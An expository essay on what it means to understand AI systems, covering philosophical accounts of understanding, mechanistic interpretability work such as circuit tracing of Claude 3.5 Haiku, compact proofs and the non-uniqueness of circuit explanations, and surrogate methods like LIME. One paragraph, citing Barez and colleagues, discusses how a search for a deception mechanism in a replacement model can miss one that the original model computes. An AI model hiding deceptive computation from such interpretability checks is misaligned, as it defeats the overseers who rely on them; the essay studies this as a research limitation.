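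The ideal gas model, a standard scientific example, falsely assumes that distant molecules exert no force on each other. To show that this falsehood itself gives understanding, Elgin's side needs to show that we would understand gases no better if we replaced it with something more accurate. Strevens thinks we can replace it with a truth, because the model, properly read, means that these forces make no difference to whether a gas approximately obeys Boyle's law, which relates its pressure to its volume. On this reading, physicists understand the gas because they grasp that truth, which the false assumption expresses indirectly.

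The two sides disagree more clearly over everyday explanations. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines believing that vandals burned down his house when faulty wiring did it, and concludes that he would not understand why it burned down. Páez responds with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it seems absurd to say that the engineer can't possibly understand the collapse. That does seem absurd, but Newton's theory is very nearly right about bridges, whereas the vandals had nothing to do with the fire. The engineer can understand the collapse despite small errors in the theory, but it doesn't follow that someone who names the wrong cause can understand the fire. Many philosophers take a middle position and require only an explanation's central claims to be true.

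A false account can also help people who later correct it. *Valuable Misunderstandings* argues that members of scientific communities sometimes reach understanding by working through one another's mistakes. Phlogiston theory is a fair example. Lavoisier repeated Priestley's experiments with "dephlogisticated air" and reinterpreted them, so Priestley's work contributed to an understanding of combustion that, on Strevens's view, Priestley himself did not have.

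### What people who understand can do

A student asked why global warming happens may correctly answer that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has increased. De Regt argues that the student may still not understand global warming, because they may have only memorised the answer. We can find out by asking what-if questions. Páez suggests asking what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. Many philosophers think that being able to answer such questions is the best sign of understanding.

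Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski equate understanding with this ability. As Páez reports their view, people understand something when they can work out how it would have turned out under other conditions, how it would respond to a change, and how to get the result they want. Páez adds that people can also show understanding by repairing, improving, profiting from or gaming a system. These tests are more practical than the simple view because an observer can see whether someone repaired the system, but not whether they grasped an explanation.

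Predicting new cases is the easiest test of understanding to set and probably the easiest to pass without understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* treats prediction as one criterion among several. Other things being equal, people understand a phenomenon better if they can predict it more precisely and in a wider range of circumstances. But someone can predict how a thing will behave without being able to say why, and science also requires the ability to explain. For example, a regular user of a chat model might predict its refusals from memory alone.

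Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, apply this approach to AI in detail. They sort the relevant abilities into six groups and illustrate them with a system that ranks job applicants:

- **Recognising.** A hiring manager sees that the system has ranked an applicant, April, tenth.
- **Assessing.** April judges whether the system rejected her unfairly.
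- **Predicting.** A careers consultant foresees that the system will rank April highly at a particular company.
- **Intervening.** April changes her application to get a better rank, or a developer changes how the system works.
- **Explaining.** Someone can say what caused the ranking, partly or completely.
- **Designing.** A developer can specify which components the system needs and how they work together.

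The later abilities usually demand more, though the order isn't strict. Someone may be able to explain an output but not judge whether it was appropriate. Knowledge of the inner workings matters more towards the end of the list. The manager needs none to read the ranking, and April may be able to improve her application if she knows which details count. A developer who wants to repair the system needs to know how it turns inputs into outputs. Training a neural network doesn't count as designing one, since a person can do it without being able to specify how the result works. The abilities are worth separating because different people need different ones, so there may be no single answer to how much an explanation of an AI system has to provide.

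Observers can misjudge a person's understanding from their abilities. A person can repeat an explanation they don't follow or guess right by luck, and a person who understands may be unable to show it. Speith and colleagues answer that repeating and guessing don't count as explaining and predicting, and that a careful tester can catch both by asking people to reword the explanation or predict a range of altered cases. They also concede that abilities may be only fallible signs of understanding rather than understanding itself. This concession matters little to anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI system, because they need understanding mostly for the abilities that come with it.

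Páez wants AI researchers to aim for understanding because he thinks true explanations of a neural network's decisions are out of reach. That premise is too strong, since researchers who have the weights can recompute every step and test what the internal states do. But Páez has another worry that doesn't depend on it. Psychologists distinguish mechanistic understanding, which concerns parts and processes, from functional understanding, which concerns purposes. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed, which is a mechanistic explanation, and because its owner wanted to wake at seven, which is a functional one. People find functional reasoning easier and readily generalise from it. Páez thinks relying on it alone amounts to trusting the model like an oracle, because a model that was right about past data may fail when the data change, and someone with only functional understanding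 would have no warning of this.

For the same reason, Páez denies that people reason properly about what-if questions when they merely adjust a model's inputs and watch the outputs. He argues that this gives them only weakly supported generalisations, whereas real what-if reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works. This seems too strict. Experimenters in every science discover causes by changing one thing at a time, and Páez himself says that tinkering with a system is a way to begin understanding it. A user may learn a lot from trying thousands of well-chosen variants of a request, though three would teach them little. Páez also thinks a simplified stand-in model can supply the missing knowledge, so the account he requires of how the relevant factors depend on each other need not be literally accurate.

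### Skills that a person has to earn

Stuart thinks we should look for skills rather than abilities in general. Most people can see what is in front of them, but nobody would call this an achievement. A radiologist who can find a tumour in an X-ray has a skill, because they had to practise and they control how they search the image. On this account, a person has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully to achieve their goals, and deserve credit for having gained those skills.

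This kind of understanding doesn't require an explanation, let alone a true one. Stuart says that chemists who skilfully controlled and measured combustion had it, even if they described their aims in terms of phlogiston. Similarly, a person who has learned through long practice how to word requests so that a model answers them understands something about the model, whatever they believe about what goes on inside it. Someone who only copies a phrase that happens to work doesn't have this understanding.

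Stuart presents this as a further kind of understanding, not a replacement for the kind Strevens and Khalifa describe. The two are connected because seeing how an explanation accounts for something often seems to be a skill as well. People have to learn to use a concept such as enthalpy, for example. If that is right, a scientist needs some pragmatic understanding before they can grasp an explanation, but a skilled user of a system may never reach an explanation of it. Stuart's account therefore covers competence but leaves open whether the competent person knows why the system behaves as it does.

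### The feeling of understanding

People usually judge whether they understand something by whether they feel that they do. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that this feeling is poor evidence. The philosopher Charles Peirce compared accepting a good explanation to turning a key in a lock, but Trout remarks that alchemists surely had the same feeling about their mistaken explanations. The ancient physician Galen presumably had it too when he blamed melancholy on black bile.

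Trout traces the feeling of understanding partly to two biases that psychologists have documented, overconfidence and hindsight. Overconfidence affects scientists too, and hindsight makes an outcome seem more predictable once we know it. A coherent story also relieves the discomfort of not knowing, and people who feel relieved tend to stop looking, which may end their inquiry too early.

The feeling of understanding sometimes accompanies true explanations. Darwin found natural selection "so satisfactory" as an explanation of species, and the physicist Jean Perrin was close to certain that molecules exist. But Perrin had a better reason than his feeling, since very different methods of measurement had given the same magnitude. Trout's examples can't establish his further claim that people have had more false experiences of understanding than genuine ones, because he chose them to make the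 point. But he needs only the weaker claim that the feeling comes with false explanations as well as true ones, which is hard to deny.

An experiment by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, published in 2002, supports him. As Speith and colleagues describe it, Rozenblit and Keil measured people's understanding of everyday objects by whether they could explain them with diagrams, and found that people had systematically overrated their understanding, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion concerns how things work, so it doesn't imply that people are equally wrong about what a familiar object will do or how to use it. A person may predict an object's behaviour well and mistake this ability for knowledge of its mechanism.

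People can easily make the same mistake about an AI model whose replies have become familiar. Speith and colleagues warn that when the provider and recipient of an explanation have conflicting interests, the provider may encourage this mistake by giving a misleading account that makes the recipient feel they understand. They therefore reject self-reports as a measure of understanding and look at what people can do, as better user studies of AI explanations also aim to.

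### A false story that works in familiar cases

Suppose the model that refused to help kill a frozen process did so because of the phrase "Can you help me". An office technician believes the model takes "kill" as a threat. By chance, the technician writes "Can you help me" only when asking how to kill a process, and types every other request as a short command. The threat story has therefore predicted every reply so far. It will fail as soon as the technician writes "Can you help me stop this process?", which the model will refuse, or "Kill this process", which it will answer.

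None of these philosophers discusses the technician, so the verdicts below come from applying their stated conditions to the case.

| Account | What it requires | Does the technician understand the refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Strevens | Grasp of a correct explanation | No. The word "kill" made no difference. At most the technician has narrow understanding. |
| Khalifa | Something close to knowledge of an explanation | No. Nobody can know that "kill" caused the refusals if it did not. |
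| De Regt | An explanation from an intelligible theory that fits the observations | Perhaps, for now. The story is easy to use and fits every reply so far, but new wording will expose it. |
| Lipton | Knowledge of causes, which may be unspoken | No, because the technician has the cause wrong. |
| Elgin | An account that is true enough for the purpose | Only if nobody cares what happens with other wording. |
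| Páez | Grasp of how the relevant factors depend on each other | No. The technician would answer simple what-if questions wrongly. |
| Speith and colleagues | Abilities, which come in degrees | Slightly. The technician can predict familiar replies but can't reliably change them or explain them. |
| Stuart | Robust skills that the person deserves credit for | Probably not. Success that depends on a habit of wording isn't robust. |
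| Trout | An accurate explanation, whatever it feels like | No, however sure the technician feels. |

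## What a mechanistic account adds and what it leaves undetermined

The technician who blamed the word "kill" had evidence that fitted two explanations equally well. Testing more varied requests would have distinguished them, but nobody can test every request. A mechanistic account adds a different kind of evidence by identifying which parts of the model responded to the request and how they led to the refusal. Someone with a correct account should be able to predict how the model will respond to untried wording and know where to intervene to change that response. Researchers have produced such accounts for parts of real models, but they disagree about how much of a large model these accounts can cover and whether the evidence ever favours one account over all the alternatives.

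### Entities, activities and organisation

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver set out an influential standard for mechanistic explanation in 2000. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, summarises it and applies it to neural networks. A mechanism consists of entities, which are parts with properties such as location and structure, and activities, which are the changes those parts bring about. These are organised so that the mechanism runs in a regular way from set-up conditions to termination conditions. When a network classifies images, set-up consists of loading the trained parameters, and the network then receives an image. Filters slide over the image and detect simple features such as edges, later layers combine these into more complex shapes, and the process ends with a probability for each class.

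Each part of a mechanism may itself be a mechanism with smaller parts, but an explanation can stop at parts that people in the field find unproblematic. Rabiza thinks single neurons are often the wrong place to stop in a neural network. Each neuron's arithmetic is simple, but studying one neuron alone rarely shows what it contributes to the network's behaviour.

Craver later graded mechanistic accounts by how much they leave out. A mechanism sketch has gaps, and filler words such as "processes" or "encodes" often hide them by naming a task without explaining how it is done. An ideally complete description includes all the parts, activities and organisational details that affect the behaviour, and nothing else. Most scientific accounts lie in between. The invented circuit behind the refusal to help with a frozen process is a sketch because it doesn't specify how one component "cancels" the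 violence pattern. Hempel had earlier called historians' accounts sketches because he thought they lacked laws, whereas Craver's sketches lack parts and activities.

Rabiza also remarks that a mechanistic explanation resembles a causal narrative, because it describes how one part acts on the next until the outcome appears. The two differ in how people can check them. A mechanism's parts are still there after the event, so researchers can change one and run the mechanism again, whereas historians can't rerun history with a milder James II to see whether the Tories and Whigs still unite.

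### Taking a network apart and rebuilding it

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that complex AI systems are best studied as biologists study organisms, since no programmer chose the systems' internal organisation. They describe three activities that help researchers discover this organisation. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into simpler functions, localisation assigns each function to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what researchers think they have learned.

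Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers generated images that activated particular neurons as strongly as possible, and sorted early-layer neurons into families by what they responded to. One family seemed to detect curves. The researchers followed its connections back to the input and found that earlier neurons detect small striped patterns, which combine into lines and rough curves, which then combine into curves.

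They then considered a rival explanation, that the neurons recognised a limited set of curved objects rather than curves in general. The neurons' responses to artificial images didn't depend on a curve's colour or on whether the shape was filled in, which counted against this explanation. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the described algorithm, and it responded to images much as the original did. The original circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm takes only a few sentences to describe.

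Kästner and Crook consider the rebuilt detector a severe test, one that the hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false. The detector shows that the described algorithm is enough to produce the behaviour, but the case that the original network works the same way also rests on the earlier tracing of connections.

To show the practical value of such work, they point to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image would not have explained the mistake, because it would not have shown why CLIP relied on the label. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and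 to predict for other objects.

### Whether networks contain explanations

Cells evolved parts with recognisable jobs, but a trained network might have no such parts. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that any network that generalises, meaning that it does well on unseen data, contains an explanation that researchers can try to extract. They start from regularities in the world, such as the equation that gives every position of a swinging pendulum from its starting point. Training data inherit such regularities. A network can handle new data only if it has picked up some of them, so it must contain some structure that captures them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an ideal description of this structure the network's "ur-explanation".

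This gives them a target for research. An account that produces the same outputs as the network has only behavioural faithfulness. To have explanatory faithfulness, its intermediate steps must also match what the network computes along the way. If $s_i$ is the account's intermediate state at layer $i$ and $x_i$ is the network's activation there, an account is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that

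$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i$$

They then define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- They are model-level. They concern the network that computes the probability of each next token, and not the larger system of prompts, tools and sampling around it.
- They are ontic, which means that they refer to things that really exist in the network and not to fictions that merely help with prediction.
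- They are causal-mechanistic. They follow a continuous chain from cause to effect, so a correlation, a general law or a statement of purpose is not enough.
- They are falsifiable, so evidence could show them to be wrong.

The threat story about the refusal fails the third condition even if it is true, because it names a cause but not the causal chain from it to the refusal. Read strictly, the condition also excludes most published mechanistic accounts, which have many gaps. It makes more sense as an ideal, like Craver's complete description.

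The argument that networks contain explanations shows that a network that generalises has some internal structure, but people may be unable to understand that structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a model could rely on what they call alien concepts, which no explanation could translate into human terms. They therefore propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, whose weaker version holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems such as neural networks. They call it a conjecture, offer no argument for it, and say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

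### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The natural explanation is that the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, but it might instead have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training. Both are how-possibly explanations, since the answer "Austin" fits either one.

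To find out which was right, the researchers needed units that were easier to read than individual neurons. They built a replacement model, which copies the original except that it has more readable parts in some places. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. The replacement model keeps the part of each layer that brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and uses features to imitate $m_\ell$, the result of the layer's further processing. A feature is a direction or pattern in activations that researchers take to stand for something. In simplified form,

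$$m_\ell \approx \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{k\to\ell}\, f_k$$

where $f_k$ lists how active each feature of layer $k$ is, and $W_{k\to\ell}$ turns those numbers into a contribution to layer $\ell$. A feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to that layer and every later one. Training reduces the difference between the two sides of the formula and also penalises the use of many features at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so a feature that responds to mentions of Texas gets the label "Texas".

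For each text they study, the researchers adjust the replacement model further. They add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as unexplained error terms, and they hold fixed the pattern of which words the model draws information from. On that one text, the adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original. The direct effect of one feature on another also becomes easy to calculate:

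$$A_{s\to t} = f_s \, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $f_s$ is the activity of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. An attribution graph is a diagram whose nodes are the words of the text, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and whose arrows are these effects. Even a short text can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then manually group features with related meanings.

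In the Dallas graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The two paths meet at features that promote the word "Austin". Direct arrows also run from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, bypassing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that real two-step reasoning takes place alongside a shortcut, so both of the original explanations were partly right.

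This account describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested whether it also held for Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

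For the main test, they ran the same analysis on a sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features that stood for California. Then, in the original Dallas sentence, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", California's capital. Similar swaps worked with places other than US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

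### What the swap confirms

The swap confirms that replacing the internal "Texas" patterns with "California" ones while the original model reads the Dallas sentence changes its answer from Austin to Sacramento. So the model's later stages can combine information about a state with the request for a capital and produce the right city. The labels are also accurate enough to predict the effect of exchanging the patterns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, drawing on Jacqueline Harding, say that a pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the model uses the information, and an intervention can make the pattern misrepresent it. The swap meets the last condition because it makes the model respond as if Dallas were in California.

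This experiment doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. A strong intervention can make a route produce an answer even if that route contributed little before. The researchers also set features to a negative multiple of their normal value rather than switching them off, and the model may never reach that state by itself. Suppressing "Dallas" helps because it shows that the "Texas" features normally depend on the city's name, but it doesn't measure each route's share.

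The swap also does not show that the labels are complete. One of the "Texas" features responds to texts about law and government in Texas. That made little difference here, but it could matter in a sentence about a court case. The experiment does not guarantee, either, that the same features would handle a question about the governor of the state containing Dallas.

A mechanistic account can also be broadly right and still get details wrong. When the same model added 36 and 59, it worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, separately from its rough total. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features for the 6, the model answered 98, which ends in 8, as 9 plus 9 would. By the same reasoning, suppressing features for the 9 should have produced a number ending in 2, as 6 plus 6 would, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading too much into such details.

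Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they have tried, and that the cases they published are successes. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, several groups have since rebuilt the method for models whose weights anyone can download, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Outsiders can therefore run similar experiments on those models, but the results can't confirm what happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

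### Relying on a replacement

The replacement model can produce the right output through the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely it imitates the original before they add the error terms. Their best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original half the time, on texts where the original predicted correctly but without great confidence. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features missed about 22% of what they were supposed to reproduce, on a normalised measure.

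They also changed features in both the adjusted replacement and the original to see whether the effects matched. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In an account with several steps, a small early mismatch can therefore become a large one by the end.

One cause of mismatches is that a feature can write to many layers at once. In a text about Copenhagen and Denmark, Ameisen and colleagues found signs that patterns for the city and the country strengthened each other over many layers. Their replacement model collapsed the repeated Copenhagen steps into features at the first layer, which hid the exchange. The direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin" may likewise represent a real shortcut or a longer path that the replacement model shortened.

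Some of the gaps are more serious. The graphs do not explain why the model draws information from some words rather than others, and sometimes that is what needs explaining. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose B. The graph traces this to a feature that responds to the correct option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In another case, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling, and the model refused it. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

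Barez and colleagues warn that this matters for safety work. If researchers search a replacement model for a mechanism of deception and find none, they have learned only that the replacement doesn't contain one, because the original may compute the same answers differently. They suggest training replacements to match the original under interventions as well as in ordinary use, and looking for a mathematical limit on how far the two can differ.

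### From a mechanism to a proof

An attribution graph that keeps every node and error term entails the model's output on one text, so it is a derivation of that output. But it is nearly as hard to read as the full arithmetic, and its error terms are unexplained. Pruning makes the graph readable, but the pruned graph no longer entails the output.

Jason Gross and colleagues showed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that a mechanistic account can sometimes shorten a derivation without breaking it. They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, and then set out to prove a statement of the form

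$$\text{accuracy of the model} \geq b$$

The obvious proof is to run the model on every possible list. With four numbers, each taking one of 64 values, there are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ lists. Anyone with a computer can do this without understanding the model. A shorter proof uses the mechanism. The model gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number to which it gives the most weight. If a mathematician can show from the model's parameters that these tendencies are strong enough, nobody needs to check every list.

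Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave better guarantees. These proofs come close to meeting both Hempel's standard and the mechanists', since the conclusion follows strictly from the weights and some mathematics, and the argument is short because it follows the model's organisation. But they concern how often the model is right over a whole class of inputs and don't explain why it gave a particular answer.

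The main obstacle to a proof is noise. A mechanistic account can ignore small irregularities in the weights, but a proof has to allow for the largest error they could cause at every step. These allowances add up until the proof guarantees little, which is a serious problem for larger models because they have many more steps.

Later work used proofs to judge between explanations. Researchers had given two accounts of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the possible rearrangements of five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, could not get a useful guarantee of the networks' accuracy from either account. Their own, more complete account let them guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects, in about a third of the time it takes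 to check every input.

### One network and thousands of accounts

A proof can show that a described mechanism is enough to reach a certain level of performance, but a different description might support an equally good proof. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one mechanistic account of a network passes the usual tests. They used networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate account.

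Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", or XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. Two of them are

$$A \oplus B = (A \lor B) \land \lnot (A \land B) = (\lnot A \land B) \lor (A \land \lnot B)$$

One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for each of the two combinations in which only one input is true, and accept either. The two methods always give the same answer as each other but have different intermediate steps, so someone who asks how a network computes XOR is asking which steps it uses and where they take place.

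Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by running each possible subset of the network by itself, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit, meaning ways of treating each neuron as a logical operation that fitted its activity. They found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where the intermediate steps might happen. A proposed match passed only if changing a step in the algorithm and changing the corresponding neurons always affected the output in the same way. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

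No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between an algorithm and the network from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but the effect levelled off after four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

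Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a single ur-explanation. Even if they are right, these results show that two common ways of testing an account can't identify that explanation. The Dallas swap is in a sense a less demanding test than the ones Méloux and colleagues used, because it tried a few interventions on a few large groups of features rather than every intervention on every intermediate step. It rules out the idea that the model had only memorised the sentence and couldn't use information about the state, but it leaves open other accounts of how the model represents the state or finds the capital.

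### Whether an account has to be the only one

One reply is that we should not expect a single correct account. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules. They can treat a nerve cell's firing as a simple activity when they explain a brain circuit, and as a whole mechanism when they explain the cell. Since no level is uniquely correct, researchers should choose the one that best serves their purpose, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception.

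This is a good answer to the worry that one method finds a single feature where another finds five narrower ones. It doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately kept the level and the purpose the same. The two XOR algorithms give different steps at the same level, rather than describing the same process in more or less detail.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic reply, that an account only has to predict and control the model's behaviour. Their experiments give this reply some support, because each of the 159 matches correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the neurons it specifies. An engineer could therefore safely use any of them to alter the output. The matches conflict only when someone claims that one of them is how the network computes XOR.

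The pragmatic reply works less well when researchers can't test every input. The XOR network has only four basic inputs, so if two accounts make the same predictions for all four, there is little room for their predictions to differ. But a language model can receive endless new texts, and two accounts that match on every tested text may make different predictions about the next one. Even someone who cares only about prediction then has a reason to care which account is closer to what the model does.

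People who want a single account can set stricter tests. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one candidate in these experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation because it has one more node than another. A more promising idea is to require that an account cover all of a network's internal states, or give causal evidence that whatever it omits makes no difference. Researchers could also combine several kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues accept that even this might fail, since physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that seem to posit different things but make identical predictions. They also accept that large language models may not have the same problem, but they want anyone who believes this to show why it would disappear.

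### How short an account can be

Another objection is that any mechanistic account of a large model must be either too long to understand or too short to be accurate. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the terabytes taken up by an advanced model's weights with an explanation a person could keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, it seems engineers could build a vastly smaller model to do the same work. The article quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as saying that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved that problem long ago.

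According to the article, a short explanation will omit rare and awkward cases in particular. Much of a model's size exists to deal with situations that no simple rule covers, and these are often the situations where accidents happen. The article recommends studying patterns across large parts of a model, as meteorologists study weather systems without following each molecule. It also notes that analysing one circuit in DeepMind's Chinchilla model took months, and that the parts researchers had identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In another example it cites, a method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave nearly the same results after researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers.

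The argument from size is sound if the aim is to explain a whole model at once, but weaker against an account of a single behaviour. The short description of the curve detector was good enough for a person to rebuild it. Engineers could replace the original detector with something simpler, and this would not be paradoxical, because the rest of the network would still be as complicated as before. Williams and colleagues add that a mechanism can have large parts as well as small ones. An account in terms of patterns across many neurons can therefore be mechanistic too, provided it explains how those patterns produce the behaviour.

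The point about rare cases is harder to answer, and researchers who build mechanistic accounts largely agree with it. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that simply makes Claude 3.5 Haiku say "during". They wrote twelve texts that the model completes with that word, and no feature was active for all twelve. A label such as "promotes the word 'during'" therefore covers many narrower features whose differences nobody has described. Lindsey and colleagues say there is almost always more to a mechanism than their narratives describe.

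Barez and colleagues think that some loss is unavoidable when researchers translate a network's scattered computations into terms a person can follow. It is difficult to estimate how much is lost, because researchers would need to understand the original computations to measure it, and they use the translation because they don't yet understand those computations.

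## Simplified stand-in models as explanations

A surrogate model is a simpler model that researchers fit to imitate a complex one and then interpret in its place. The replacement models in circuit tracing imitate parts of a network's internal computation. Other surrogates imitate only a model's outputs, so people can build them without access to its weights. This makes them attractive for explaining decisions about loans, bail or medical care, where the person affected usually can't inspect the model.

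### One refused loan

The best-known method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Local" means LIME explains one output at a time, and "model-agnostic" means it works for any model people can query.

Suppose a bank's model gives each loan application a score from 0 to 1, and the bank lends at 0.5 or above. An applicant with an income of $32,000 and debts of $10,000 scores 0.40. To explain the refusal, LIME makes many altered copies of the application and runs the bank's model on each one. It then fits a linear equation to the scores, in which every extra $1,000 of income or debt adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and it gives most weight to the copies that are closest to the real application. (For a text, LIME deletes words instead, and for an image it greys out patches.) In slightly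 simplified form, the equation it chooses is

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ is the real application, $z$ is an altered copy, $f(z)$ is the bank's score for it, and $g(z)$ is the score from a candidate equation $g$ in the class $G$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the copy and the original grows, and $\sigma$ sets how fast. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, for instance by limiting how many inputs the equation may use.

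The table gives invented figures for seven applications, with distance in thousands of dollars and $\sigma = 3$.

| Income | Debt | Bank's score | Weight in the fit | Score from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32,000 | $10,000 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| $34,000 | $10,000 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| $32,000 | $8,000 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| $32,000 | $12,000 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
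| $32,000 | $0 | 0.25 | below 0.0001 | 0.60 |
| $60,000 | $10,000 | 0.70 | below 0.0001 | 1.24 |

The fitted equation, with changes in thousands of dollars, is

$$g = 0.40 + 0.03\,\Delta_{\text{income}} - 0.02\,\Delta_{\text{debt}}$$

The bank's model also uses the applicant's years in their current job, but small changes to that figure hardly affect the score, so the equation leaves it out.

The equation matches the model close to the real application but goes wrong further away. At an income of $60,000, it gives a score above the maximum. It also implies that the applicant would get the loan by paying off the whole debt, but doing so would lower the model's score to 0.25, because the model has learned to treat people who owe nothing as people with no record of repaying.

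The bank could have told the applicant only that an income of $36,000 would have been enough. White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, argue that a single what-if statement like this is a shallow explanation because it doesn't show how much each input matters or how the inputs combine. In their loan example, raising income from $32,000 to $35,000 reverses a refusal, but $34,000 might be enough if the applicant also enrolled on an MBA. They want an equation that supports many what-if statements, along with a report of how much its output differs from the model's. One of their equations gave a probability of 0.61 where the model gave 0.57.

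Some evidence suggests that LIME finds the right inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on models so simple that they knew which words each one used, and LIME recovered more than 90% of these words. They also deliberately trained a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it, but only 3 did after seeing which parts of the images LIME highlighted. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The students found a serious fault without knowing anything about the classifier's circuits, but they had studied machine learning, so the result may not carry over to loan applicants.

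### The charge of rationalisation

Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations "must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. A simpler surrogate must therefore misrepresent the model somewhere. Even one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person reading it may not know which cases those are.

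A second problem, which Rudin considers more important, is that a surrogate can predict a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so it could have helped ProPublica's linear model approximate their nonlinear effects, even if COMPAS never used race.

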